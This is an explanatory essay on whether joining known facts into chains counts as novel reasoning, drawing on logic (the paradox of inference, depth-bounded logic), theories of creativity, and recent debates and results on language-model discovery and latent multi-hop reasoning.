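# Is joining known facts into a chain novel reasoning?

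## What is the dispute about?

Much of human reasoning runs in chains, in which each fact or inference is the starting point for the next. A leads to B, B leads to C, and so on to Z. The conclusion can be surprising even when every step was already familiar. Logicians, psychologists and patent lawyers have long disagreed about whether such a conclusion counts as new. In the 2020s the disagreement spread to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some people hold that a program that reaches a conclusion this way has only chained known inferences. Others reply that intelligence consists of finding the right steps when nobody has pointed them out.

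*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) includes the question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The answer is radon, because the inventor Nikola Tesla died at 86 and radon is element 86. The number 86 is the bridge, the intermediate item that the two facts share, and it does not appear in the question. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call the joining of separately learned facts "composition".

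The answer depends on three things. The first is knowing the links, since a person who doesn't know how old Tesla was cannot start. The second is carrying out the steps, which means recalling 86, keeping it in mind and using it to look up an element. A person who knows both facts can still make a mistake here, for instance by picking the element next to the right one in the periodic table. The third is the route, meaning the choice of which links to use and in what order. The person who wrote the Tesla question has already chosen the route by telling the reader to find an age and then an element.

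Suppose the request were only "Find something that connects Nikola Tesla with radon." A well-read person might know 200 facts about Tesla (his birthplace, his patents, his quarrel with Edison) and 50 about radon (it is a gas, it is radioactive, it collects in cellars). That makes 10,000 pairs to consider, nearly all of them useless, and longer chains multiply the number again. The chain uses the same facts and inferences as before, but the person now has to find which facts to join. The dispute is about how far that search counts as novel reasoning.

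### The two arguments

The deflationary argument, so called because it lets the air out of a claim to originality, runs as follows.

- D1. The reasoner already knew every link in the chain.
- D2. Joining one link to the next is a routine operation that adds no content of its own.
- D3. Someone who joins known links by routine operations contributes nothing new.
- D4. Therefore the reasoner who reached Z did no novel reasoning.

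The counter-argument starts from the same place.

- R1. The reasoner already knew every link in the chain.
- R2. Those links allow a vast number of chains, most of which lead nowhere of interest.
- R3. Nobody told the reasoner which links to use or in what order.
- R4. Finding a route that nobody supplied is itself reasoning, over and above knowing the links and joining them.
- R5. Therefore the reasoner did something new, although every link was old.

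The two sides disagree about D3. A defender of the counter-argument can accept D1 and D2, because nobody thinks it takes much insight to get from "86" to "element 86". But the defender denies that these two premises cover everything the reasoner did.

A deflationist can answer in two ways. One is to deny R4 by saying that choosing a route is also routine, a matter of trying combinations until something fits. Whether that is right depends on what one is willing to call reasoning. The other is to deny R3 by saying that somebody supplied the route in this case, either in the wording of the question or in a text the reasoner had seen. That is a factual question, and the answer can vary from case to case. People arguing about language models often switch between these two answers.

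Both lines of thought appear in MAA's *AI Solves an 80-Year-Old Erdős Problem*, a 2026 article from the Mathematical Association of America about a language model that refuted a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The article notes that the model used ideas and strategies that mathematicians had already explored, and that a graduate student who had done the same "would now be a celebrity". The comparison is a fair point against D3, since it shows that mathematicians give people credit for routes, but it does not quite refute D3. A deflationist could say that the student would be famous for persistence and the importance of the result, and that neither of these is novelty of reasoning.

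### What "new" can mean

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "new", which people use in at least four senses.

1. New to the reasoner. A pupil who works out the radon answer unaided has learned something, whatever the encyclopedias already contain.
2. Absent from the written record. Nobody has published the result. This sense gets a lot of attention in the case of language models because they learn from written text. It is also cheap: multiply two random forty-digit numbers and the product almost certainly appears in no book.
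3. Out of reach of routine method. No standard procedure, applied in the standard way, would have delivered the result. The forty-digit product fails this test. The boundary moves over time, too. Solving cubic equations made reputations in sixteenth-century Italy and is now a matter of applying a formula.
4. Resting on a new concept. The result depends on an idea that was not in the stock before, as the theory of evolution depended on the idea of natural selection.

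D4 is false in the first sense whenever the reasoner did not already know the end of the chain, and it is often false in the second. It is nearly true by definition in the fourth sense, because a chain made only of familiar links introduces no new concept. The real dispute is about the third sense, since a standard method may or may not have found a long chain of easy steps.

People who judge actual discoveries do not usually insist on a new concept. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly*, a 2026 essay on the same Erdős result, concedes that "new information" is hard to define, then lists what made this case seem different in kind: the result was verifiably true and non-trivial, people had spent time on the problem and failed, and the model was reportedly a general one, not built for this problem. The failed human attempts roughly stand in for the third sense, but nothing on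 the list corresponds to the fourth.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew two distinctions that later writers keep returning to. One, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, separates psychological creativity (P-creativity), which produces an idea new to the person who has it, from historical creativity (H-creativity), which produces an idea that nobody has had before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, so the girl's remark is not H-creative, but it would be odd to deny her any imagination. Boden would hesitate if an adult had been steering the conversation, encouraging the girl to use figures of speech and even mentioning one or more of the ingredients. In the terms used above, the adult would then have supplied part of the route, and the girl would deserve less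 credit.

H-creativity is close to absence from the written record, but an idea can be missing from the record without being new to history. For example, every laboratory technician may know a trick that nobody has bothered to publish.

Boden also distinguishes three kinds of creativity by how an idea comes about. Combinational creativity, as New Art Examiner summarises it, yields unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas. Exploratory creativity finds unnoticed possibilities within an accepted way of thinking, as when a composer writes a new fugue by the usual rules. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, making possible ideas that the old rules excluded. A chain of known links belongs under the first two kinds. For Boden, then, "it is only a combination" describes the kind of creativity present and is not an objection to calling something creative. In *Computer Models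 of Creativity*, Boden (2009) thought that AI could model all three kinds, and that whether a computer could "really" be creative was a philosophical question with no clear answer.

It is also ambiguous what "novel" describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) points out that people apply "creative" to a person, a process or a product. "Novel reasoning" refers to a process, but the evidence is mostly about products, such as a proof or a cure, and a novel product does not by itself show how its maker arrived at it.

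### How a language model learns and reasons

A language model starts out as a program for predicting text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. After trillions of these adjustments, the model can complete "Tesla died at the age of" correctly because the fact appeared in its training text. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers.

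The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The AI researcher Yann LeCun once compared prediction to the bulk of a cake and RL to the cherry on top. *How did large language models get that way* calls the comparison outdated by 2025 and certainly by 2026, because RL has grown so much. RL works best where a computer can check the result, for instance by running code. Cunningham (2026), in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, observes that a stream of announced discoveries accompanied the spread of this kind of training. The timing is suggestive, but it does not establish that the training caused the discoveries.

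The difference matters for R3. Prediction rewards a model for reproducing what people wrote, including any routes they wrote down. Scoring only the final answer can also reward a route that appears in no text.

A model can work through a chain in writing or internally. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before it answers, such as "Tesla died at 86; element 86 is radon". Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next one. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the technique began in 2022 as a prompting trick, and from 2024 developers trained models to do it unasked. Writing out the steps can help a lot. According to *Chain of Thought Explained*, from the Canadian AI institute Amii, a language model needs a chain of thought to determine reliably whether a road network contains a route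 between two cities. The written steps add no new data. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman propose that the steps help because they let a reasoner connect things it has never seen together through things it has seen together.

In latent reasoning, the model works internally and has to answer at once, with no written steps. Balesni, Korbak and Evans report in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) that earlier work had found models weak at this, while Greenblatt found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions this way. Where the linked facts come from also matters. In the talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans contrasts a model given both "A implies B" and "A" in its prompt with one that met the two statements in separate training documents and has to bring them together itself.

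A model's chain of thought is not a dependable record of how it reached its answer. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment from the laboratory of Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, in which replacing correct written steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not hurt performance on a formal reasoning task. The experiment leaves open whether the model found a route to the answer in some way that the text does not show. Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that models perform "approximate retrieval", something between matching patterns and reasoning but nearer to matching patterns. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *On the Stochastic Nature and Abductive Appearance of Large Language Models*, arguing that models generate text from learned associations and only appear to perform abduction, which is inference to the explanation that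 best fits the evidence. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta the opposite, that "the model is reasoning like a human would".

### How people put the question to language models

The best-known version of the challenge comes from the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel. On his podcast in 2023, he asked Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, why models that had memorised practically all of human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and that a cure for one might treat the other. Amodei agreed that the models had made no big discoveries. He saw "ordinary creativity" in them and thought their skill was not yet high enough, but admitted that he had no real answer to why their advantage in knowledge had not already led to discoveries.

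In February 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen reposted the question on his blog, in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025), remarking that Patel had received no good answers. In April Patel put it to the writer Scott Alexander and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, again on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Alexander answered that people miss such connections too. For example, hardly anyone notices that "happy", "hapless" and "perhaps" share a root until they read it in a dictionary, and then it seems obvious. He argued that connections are hard to come up with, even though they are easy to check, because there are far too many combinations to try without good rules of thumb. Patel objected that people do sometimes manage it, and cited the scholar David Anthony, who used shared words for "wheel" and "cart" to infer a common ancestral people behind the languages of India and Europe. Kokotajlo's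 explanation was that nobody had trained the models to look for connections.

Patel's question assumes D1, since its point is that the models already have the facts. It also assumes that connecting them would be a discovery, which D3 denies. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (June 2025) asked instead whether models display intelligence or just draw on a repository of existing knowledge. This choice leaves out the possibility at the centre of the counter-argument, that a reasoner might show intelligence in how it draws on existing knowledge.

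Cole Wyeth, a sceptic about language models, claimed in February 2025 that they had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". Abram Demski, an AI researcher, replied with a second-hand story about a chemist who could not get one step of a synthesis to work and found no help online. A language model offered a plausible explanation of the failure and suggested a changed setup, which worked. The fix seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed the model had picked it up from a web page, but he could not find it anywhere, even once he knew the details. Demski drew only a "weak conclusion", that the number of novel insights was more than zero, and asked readers for confirmation or better examples. He was right to be cautious, because the story is a rumour and a failed search cannot show that the fix was missing from the training text. Even taken at face value,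 the story establishes novelty in the second sense but is little evidence about the third.

In the discussion that followed, Wyeth said that proving an open mathematical conjecture would change his mind, provided that nobody had constructed it for the purpose, but that spotting errors in unpublished code would not. His general standard was "conceptual knowledge production". His claim is now out of date. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reports novel discoveries by language models in many fields, including an AI-assisted counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known open problem in algebra. However, Wyeth's two standards are not equivalent. A model could settle an old conjecture with a long chain of known results and no new concept, which would meet his test about conjectures but leave it arguable whether the model had produced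 conceptual knowledge.

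## Can a conclusion be new if it follows from facts already known?

The deflationary argument is much older than computers, and it applies to every valid deduction, whoever makes it. A deduction is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. In a 1934 logic textbook, which D'Agostino (2014) quotes in *Analytic Inference and the Informational Meaning of the Logical Operators*, the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel pointed out the awkward consequence that no inference can be both valid and useful. An inference is invalid if its premises do not contain the conclusion, and useless if they do, because the conclusion is then nothing new.

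Logicians call this question the paradox of inference. It is a paradox because mathematics consists largely of valid deductions, and yet people learn things from it. For example, someone who has just read Euclid's axioms does not yet know Pythagoras's theorem.

### Mill's charge and Frege's seeds

John Stuart Mill had made a related charge in *A System of Logic* (1843). In a passage that Buckner (2007) reproduces, Mill grants that every syllogism, "considered as an argument to prove the conclusion", begs the question. His example is "All men are mortal; Socrates is a man; therefore Socrates is mortal." According to this charge, nobody can be sure that all men are mortal without already being sure that Socrates is. *Do Syllogisms Commit the Petitio Principii* traces the complaint back at least to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus.

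Mill still thought reasoning had value. In his view, we really infer that Socrates is mortal from the many people who have died, and "all men are mortal" is a kind of memorandum that records past inferences and licenses further ones. De Donato Rodríguez, in *On John Stuart Mill’s Notions of Logic and Argument*, blames the charge on Mill's radical empiricism and argues that Mill missed how people gain knowledge from a deduction even when the premises already contain its conclusion.

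Whether the charge holds depends on how a person came to know the general premise. If the only way to know it were to check every case, the syllogism would be circular. But a short proof shows that the square of any odd number is odd, and a person can follow that proof without ever thinking about 7,777,777. They can then conclude that the square of 7,777,777 is odd, a fact they did not need in order to accept the premise.

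Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, questioned the word "contained" instead. In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), he argued against Kant, who had thought that purely analytic judgments only spell out what a person already has in mind. Frege answered that definitions contain their conclusions as seeds contain plants, not as a house contains its beams. Unlike the beams, the plant can't be found by inspection. He added that a proof often needs several definitions together, so no single one contains the result. This closely resembles a chain, where no link on its own leads from A to Z. But the simile gives no measure of how much reasoning a given conclusion takes, and later logicians wanted one.

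### Why the standard measure gives deduction nothing

In the early 1950s Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap developed a theory of semantic information, which measures what a statement tells us by the possibilities it rules out. "It will rain in June" rules out little, while "it will rain at noon on 3 June" rules out a lot. D’Agostino and Floridi (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, give the two standard formulas, where Pr(P) is the probability of a statement P before any evidence comes in:

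- content: CONT(P) = 1 − Pr(P)
- informativeness, in bits: INF(P) = −log₂ Pr(P)

Take a small argument with three premises.

- Ann has a key or Ben has a key (p or q).
- If Ann has a key, they can get in (if p then r).
- If Ben has a key, they can get in (if q then r).
- Therefore they can get in (r).

Each of p, q and r can be true or false, which makes eight possible situations. Suppose all eight are equally likely. The premises rule out five of them, so their content is 5/8, or about 1.4 bits. The conclusion rules out four, so its content is 1/2, or one bit. The premises already ruled out those four, so the conclusion adds no content to them.

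The same thing happens with every valid deduction. If the conclusion follows, the statement "if the premises are true, the conclusion is true" holds in every possible situation. Its probability is therefore 1, and its information content, −log₂ 1, is zero. On this measure, the proof of Fermat's last theorem adds nothing to its premises, just like the argument about the keys. The theory also has the odd result that a contradiction carries the most information of all, because it rules out every situation. Bar-Hillel and Carnap noticed this result and accepted it.

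The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction, after C. D. Broad's remark that the unsolved problems of induction were a scandal of philosophy. Hintikka said that any clever first-year student will ask in what sense deduction gives us new information, since "what point would there otherwise be to logic and mathematics?"

Carl Hempel argued in 1945 that a theorem contains nothing that is not already in its axioms, but may be psychologically new because we had not noticed what the axioms imply. Duncombe, in *The Scandal of Deduction and Aristotle's Method for Discovering Syllogisms* (2020), quotes Hintikka's complaint that this answer turns deduction into "some sort of intellectual psycho-analysis". Whether a theorem was new would depend on the reader's history. In the terms of the previous section, Hempel allows that a deduction can be new to the reasoner, but not in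 any stronger sense.

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that the difficulty came from our notation, and that in a good enough notation we could see by inspection that a conclusion follows. A truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for the basic statements, comes close to such a notation. The table for the keys has only eight rows, so we can check it at a glance. But each additional basic statement doubles the number of rows. A hundred basic statements give about 10³⁰ rows, which would take a computer checking a billion rows per second about 40 trillion years.

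The problem is worse in first-order logic, which adds the words "every" and "some", because no mechanical procedure can decide, for every argument in it, whether the conclusion follows. Hintikka concluded that a measure of information that nobody can calculate is "well-nigh absurd". People use the idea of information to keep track of what they know, but under this measure they would know things that they have no way of finding out they know.

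### Surface and depth information

Hintikka proposed distinguishing two kinds of information. In the definitions that Sagüillo (2014) quotes in *Hintikka on Information and Deduction*, a sentence's depth information is everything that logic could ever extract from it, and its surface information is the part it gives explicitly. Deduction can increase surface information but not depth information.

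Hintikka's method applies to sentences with layers of "every" and "some". "Everyone admires someone", for example, has two layers. For a given number of layers, Hintikka lists all the kinds of world that one can describe, and a sentence's information consists of the kinds that it excludes. Some descriptions on the list are contradictory, but the contradiction may show only in a more detailed description with more layers, which covers more individuals at once. As the reasoner adds layers, he rules out more of these impossible descriptions, and the surface information grows towards the depth information.

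Some familiar proofs in geometry introduce an object that the theorem does not mention. To prove that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, one draws a line through a corner, parallel to the opposite side. Hintikka held that some deductions are informative because their steps bring in new individuals, such as this line, and he connected such steps with Kant's view that mathematics extends our knowledge.

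The main objection to the proposal is that it covers too little. Sagüillo credits the philosopher Sebastian Sequoiah-Grayson with a detailed reconstruction that shows why it cannot be a general solution. The distinction applies only to some arguments about relations between individuals, such as admiring or lying between. It doesn't help with arguments that use only simple properties such as "is mortal", which include Aristotle's syllogisms, or with propositional logic, which covers only "and", "or", "if" and "not". In these cases surface and depth information are always equal, so by this measure the argument about the keys still adds nothing. Hintikka accepted this because truth tables can settle any question in propositional logic. But some tables would take trillions of years to check, so the arguments they test are hardly trivial in practice.

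Sagüillo objects instead that there is only one kind of information and that Hintikka has confused it with people's access to it. As he puts it, "propositions imply and people infer". Implication is a relation between statements that holds before anyone thinks about them, so a person can know the premises without knowing that Z follows. Formal theories of knowledge often blur this distinction by assuming logical omniscience, the idealisation that anyone who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. A logically omniscient reader of Euclid would know all of Euclidean geometry after reading the axioms. Sagüillo thinks the paradox of inference and the puzzle about omniscience rest on the same confusion.

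I find no fault with this as an answer to Cohen and Nagel.

It separates two things that the paradox treats as one, since "contained" describes how statements are related and "new" describes what somebody knows. It also limits what D1 can prove, because someone can know every link in a chain without knowing its conclusion. But it offers no way to say that one deduction achieves more than another. Inferring "this is a triangle" from "this is a right-angled triangle" and working through a two-hundred-page proof both count as coming to know what was already implied.

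### Information in hand and information assumed

D'Agostino and Floridi supplied a scale for propositional logic, where Hintikka had given up. They start from the information a reasoner actually holds. In classical logic every statement is either true or false, but a reasoner may hold neither the information that it is true nor the information that it is false. A reasoner can also hold "p or q" without holding either half. D'Agostino borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett, in which Captain Hardy may have heard the dying Nelson say either "Kismet, Hardy" or "Kiss me, Hardy" and been unable to tell which.

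Some inferences need only the information in hand. These are typical rules:

- from "p or q" and "not p", infer q
- from "if p then r" and p, infer r
- from "if p then r" and "not r", infer "not p"
- from "p and q", infer p

An inference that uses only rules of this kind has depth 0. D'Agostino and Floridi compare such steps to the easy moves in a sudoku, where the digits already on the grid leave only one possibility for a cell. They count depth-0 inferences as uninformative, because anyone who understands the words "or", "if", "and" and "not" can draw the conclusion using only the information in the premises.

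The argument about the keys is different. The rule for "or" applies only when we know that one of the two people has no key. The rules for "if" apply only when we know that Ann has a key, that Ben has one, or that they cannot get in. The premises don't give any of this information, so the reasoner has to assume something temporarily.

1. Suppose that Ann has a key. Then, by the second premise, they can get in.
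2. Suppose instead that Ann has no key. Then, by the first premise, Ben has one, and by the third premise they can get in.
3. Ann either has a key or doesn't, and they can get in both ways. So they can get in.

This is one case split, so the inference has depth 1. The assumption about Ann is in neither the premises nor the conclusion, but the reasoner needs it to get from one to the other. D'Agostino and Floridi call such a temporary assumption "virtual information", after the virtual particles of physics, which appear and quickly vanish. They compare the reasoner to an inhabitant of a two-dimensional world who wants to lay a triangle on top of its mirror image, which is possible only by lifting the triangle out of the plane and putting it back down.

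Greater depths come from assumptions inside assumptions. At depth 2, the reasoner supposes that p is true and, while still supposing it, has to split again on another statement. In general, a conclusion follows at depth k if, for some statement, it follows at depth k − 1 both when the reasoner assumes that statement true and when the reasoner assumes it false. In the 2009 version, only nesting counts towards depth, so a reasoner can make many splits one after another without adding any. This gives a series of depth-bounded logics, each strictly stronger than the one before. Every valid argument in propositional logic can be derived at some depth, but no single depth is enough for all of them.

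The depth also limits how long it takes to check an argument. Let n be the number of symbols in the premises and conclusion. At depth 0, a computer can decide whether the conclusion follows in a number of steps that grows no faster than n². For each fixed depth k, D'Agostino and Floridi (2009) give a bound that grows as n^(2k+2). D'Agostino (2014) gives a smaller bound, n^(k+2), but for a slightly different definition that allows one split at each level instead of a series. For an argument of 100 symbols, ignoring constant factors, the 2009 bound is 10⁴ steps at depth 0, 10⁸ at depth 1 and 10¹² at depth 2.

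All of these bounds are polynomial, which is what computer scientists usually mean by a feasible computation. Without a limit on depth, the exponent is unbounded. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that deciding validity in full propositional logic is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also yield fast methods for a huge class of other hard problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. This is D'Agostino and Floridi's answer to the scandal. If no feasible procedure can derive the conclusion from the premises, it makes little sense to say that a person who has the premises already has the information in the conclusion.

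On this scale, a simple chain has depth 0 however long it is. Given A, "if A then B", "if B then C" and so on up to Z, a reasoner reaches Z by using the second rule on the list 25 times and never has to assume anything. D'Agostino and Floridi give an example with seven premises and eleven steps that also has depth 0. By this measure, the deflationist is right about simple chains. But the measure starts from premises that somebody has already laid out, so it doesn't include the work of finding them.

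Depth may also be a poor measure of how difficult people find an argument. D'Agostino suggests that it may measure the "cognitive effort" of recognising that an inference is valid, but says the idea needs testing. Most people see the argument about the keys at once, although it has depth 1, but need pencil and paper for the eleven-step argument, which has depth 0. The length of an argument clearly adds to the effort, even if depth does too.

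The choice of definition matters too. If a conclusion counted as following at depth 0 whenever denying it led to a contradiction at depth 0, the argument about the keys would move to depth 0. If they cannot get in, neither Ann nor Ben has a key, which contradicts the first premise. D'Agostino and Floridi considered this definition and set it aside because it breaks chaining. P could follow from the premises, and Q from the premises together with P, without Q following from the premises alone. That is a good reason for a logician, but it means the boundary between informative and uninformative inferences depends partly on what one wants from a logic.

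### Turing's reply to Lovelace

The idea that knowing some facts means already knowing their consequences also affected early arguments about machines. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer Charles Babbage had designed, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing (1950) considered two variants of her objection, one of which is that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied by asking who could be certain that their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching", or the result of following well-known general principles. Turing used the seed, Frege's image for how a conclusion can be more than a repetition, to suggest that human originality might be less than it seems.

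The other variant is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing said that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had worked out what to expect hurriedly and carelessly. He knew that this would not silence a critic, who could credit the surprise to Turing rather than the machine. His more important point was that people expect no surprises because they assume that a mind that learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Turing called this a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone. He wrote that the assumption is useful in many settings but leads people to think that there is "no virtue in the mere working out of consequences".

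This is logical omniscience again, twelve years before Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* made it a standard topic. It only partly answers Lovelace. A machine that follows its makers' instructions exactly can still tell them something they did not know, but a calculator can do that too, so this does not show that the machine originated anything.

### Useful without being new

All these answers are attempts to find something new in the conclusion. Duncombe argues that Aristotle would have seen no need for this. Duncombe sets out the scandal as an argument with two premises: a valid deduction has no novel conclusion, and an argument with no novel conclusion is useless. Hempel and Hintikka both attack the first premise and take the second for granted, while Aristotle, on Duncombe's reading, rejects the second.

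The evidence is a method in the *Prior Analytics* for finding syllogisms. The reasoner starts with the conclusion and looks for a middle term, which appears in both premises and joins them. This report calls the middle term a bridge. Suppose the conclusion is "every biologist is a scholar". The reasoner makes two lists, one of the things that every biologist is and one of the kinds of people who are all scholars.

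- Every biologist is: rational, human, a scientist.
- These are all scholars: geneticists, physicists, scientists.

"Scientist" is on both lists, so it can serve as the middle term. Every scientist is a scholar and every biologist is a scientist, so every biologist is a scholar. The reasoner had the conclusion from the start, so Duncombe infers that it cannot be novel. The deduction can still make someone certain of what they only believed, or help them understand it by connecting it with things they know better. A teacher can use it to show a pupil why something is true when the pupil has only taken it on trust. And in the formal debates of Aristotle's time, where both players knew which conclusion the questioner was aiming for, the questioner could use it to work out which premises to get the opponent to accept.

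Duncombe's case is persuasive about usefulness, but it relies on a thin notion of novelty, because someone can have a conclusion in mind without knowing that it is true. Mathematicians may have a conjecture in mind for eighty years before somebody proves it, and the proof gives them new knowledge even though the wording of the conjecture hasn't changed. Even in the cases of teaching and understanding, someone could say that the deduction was useful because it supplied a new reason. Aristotle's method does show that the middle of an argument can be new when both ends are already known.

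Finding that middle by this method may also take little insight. Duncombe describes comparing the lists as mechanical, something a person can do without insight, although drawing them up seems to need some understanding of the terms. Deductions that nobody could do in their head can be mechanical too. An argument with twenty basic statements has a truth table of just over a million rows, which an ordinary laptop can fill in almost at once. The answer may be unknown to everyone until the program finishes, and it may matter a great deal, but the program only follows a standard procedure. So a deflationist can give up the claims that Z was trivial and that anyone who knew the links already knew it, and still maintain that getting there was routine.

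## If every step is familiar, what is left for the reasoner to do?

If joining known links is mere routine, then so is every proof ever written, which is an awkward conclusion. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the definition of a proof that David Hilbert proposed about a century ago. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or a statement B that follows from two earlier statements, A and "if A then B". Every link in such a list is familiar by design, and a clerk could join the links by applying that one rule.

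If D3 is true, nobody who has proved a theorem, including Euclid, has done any novel reasoning. Philosophers say that an argument like this proves too much. It can't show that a machine's proof is less original than a person's, because it applies equally to both. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch (2026) joked about the double standard of saying that AI is "merely combining known ideas" while most mathematicians come up with new ideas and write them up well.

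A deflationist can reply that mathematicians don't work in Hilbert's tiny steps. Nesterov agrees, and doubts that anyone has ever submitted an article that strictly followed Hilbert's system. Published proofs take bigger steps and often introduce new lemmas and definitions, so perhaps the novelty lies there. But then the answer depends on how big a step counts as one link. A new lemma is an unfamiliar link, but its own proof can be broken down into familiar ones, and a new definition in a formal proof is only shorthand for something that could be written out in full. D1 is true of every proof if we count the smallest steps, but false of many if we count the steps mathematicians use. A deflationist can choose to count the bigger steps, but has to do so for both people and machines.

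One could also consistently accept the consequence that no proof is novel reasoning. On that view, mathematicians don't do novel reasoning when they prove theorems, so it isn't much of a criticism to say that a language model doesn't do it either.

### What the Tortoise would not grant

Even when somebody has written out all the links in the right order, the reasoner still has to draw the conclusion. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, turned this into a comic dialogue in 1895. The Tortoise accepts two statements from Euclid:

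- (A) If two things both equal a third, they equal each other.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle both equal a third thing.

The Tortoise then challenges Achilles to make it accept Z, that the two sides are equal. Achilles asks it to grant C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still declines to accept Z. So Achilles asks for D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants that too, and asks him to write it down. When the narrator comes back some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise says there are several million to go.

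Carroll's dialogue drew no response in his lifetime but is now a classic in the philosophy of logic, according to Abeles and Moktefi's introduction to it, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (2017). Carroll doesn't state a moral, but the usual one is that a rule of inference is not an extra premise, and that adding premises can never replace using the rule. A computer file could contain "A leads to B", "B leads to C" and a full description of how to join them, but a program would still have to act on that description to produce "A leads to C".

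So having the links and the rule is not yet reasoning. But the step Carroll adds is small. The program that acts on the description might be three lines long, and a deflationist has already called that part routine in D2. The Tortoise also has an unusually easy task, because it starts with only the two premises it needs.

### What a route costs

Suppose a reasoner can make any of 20 moves at each step and the conclusion is ten steps away. There are 20¹⁰ possible routes, or about 10 trillion, but checking a route that somebody else has found takes only ten steps.

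A computer that tried a billion routes per second would finish all 10 trillion in under three hours, so the search is still feasible at this length. At twenty steps, the same computer would need about 3.3 billion years, although there are only twice as many steps to check.

| | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to check one route | 10 | 20 |
| Routes, with 20 moves at each step | about 10 trillion | about 10²⁶ |
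| Partial routes, working from both ends | 6.4 million | about 20 trillion |
| Routes, with 3 moves worth trying at each step | 59,049 | about 3.5 billion |

Working from both ends greatly reduces the search. Exploring five steps forward from the start gives 20⁵, or 3.2 million, partial routes. Exploring five steps back from the goal gives another 3.2 million, if there are also 20 options at each backward step. Wherever a forward route meets a backward one, the two form a complete route. Aristotle's method of comparing two lists to find a middle term is the smallest case, with one step from each end. Mathematicians do something similar. Asterisk's *automating math* describes how they "backward chain" from the theorem they want to a set of simpler lemmas, some of which they may already have proved.

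Working backward requires a goal. Someone trying to prove a conjecture has one, but someone looking for any interesting consequence of known facts does not, and must also recognise a good conclusion on reaching it. Patel's question about why language models had not made discoveries was mostly about this harder kind of search.

The last row of the table describes a reasoner who can tell at each step which three moves are worth trying, and who never discards the right one. At ten steps, this cuts the search by a factor of more than 170 million, and no plausible improvement in hardware would do as much. The reasoner doesn't need to know the goal in advance, although having one makes it easier to judge which moves are promising.

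### Finding and checking

The gap between finding and checking is the subject of the best-known open question in computer science, P versus NP, which is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Lance Fortnow's example, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do almost instantly. Nobody knows a significantly faster way to find such a group than trying every group of 300, and there are more than 10²⁶³ of those among even a thousand users.

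Proofs have the same structure. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, recounts that Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956 about a machine that could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps. Gödel saw that if such a machine existed, mathematicians could leave all their thinking about yes-or-no questions to it.

On 3 December 2026, with P versus NP still open, Fortnow wrote that he believed P≠NP but did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. The previous month, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved VP≠VNP, a version of P≠NP for algebraic circuits, which compute by adding and multiplying. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had regarded VP≠VNP as a "warmup" to P≠NP since the late 1970s.

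If P equals NP and the algorithm is fast in practice, a standard procedure can find proofs of reasonable length, and the deflationist can say that choosing a route is routine after all. If P does not equal NP, no procedure can find such proofs quickly in every case. But Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that even if P≠NP, programs could still do well on the problems people care about. Neither answer would therefore establish how hard it was to find a particular route.

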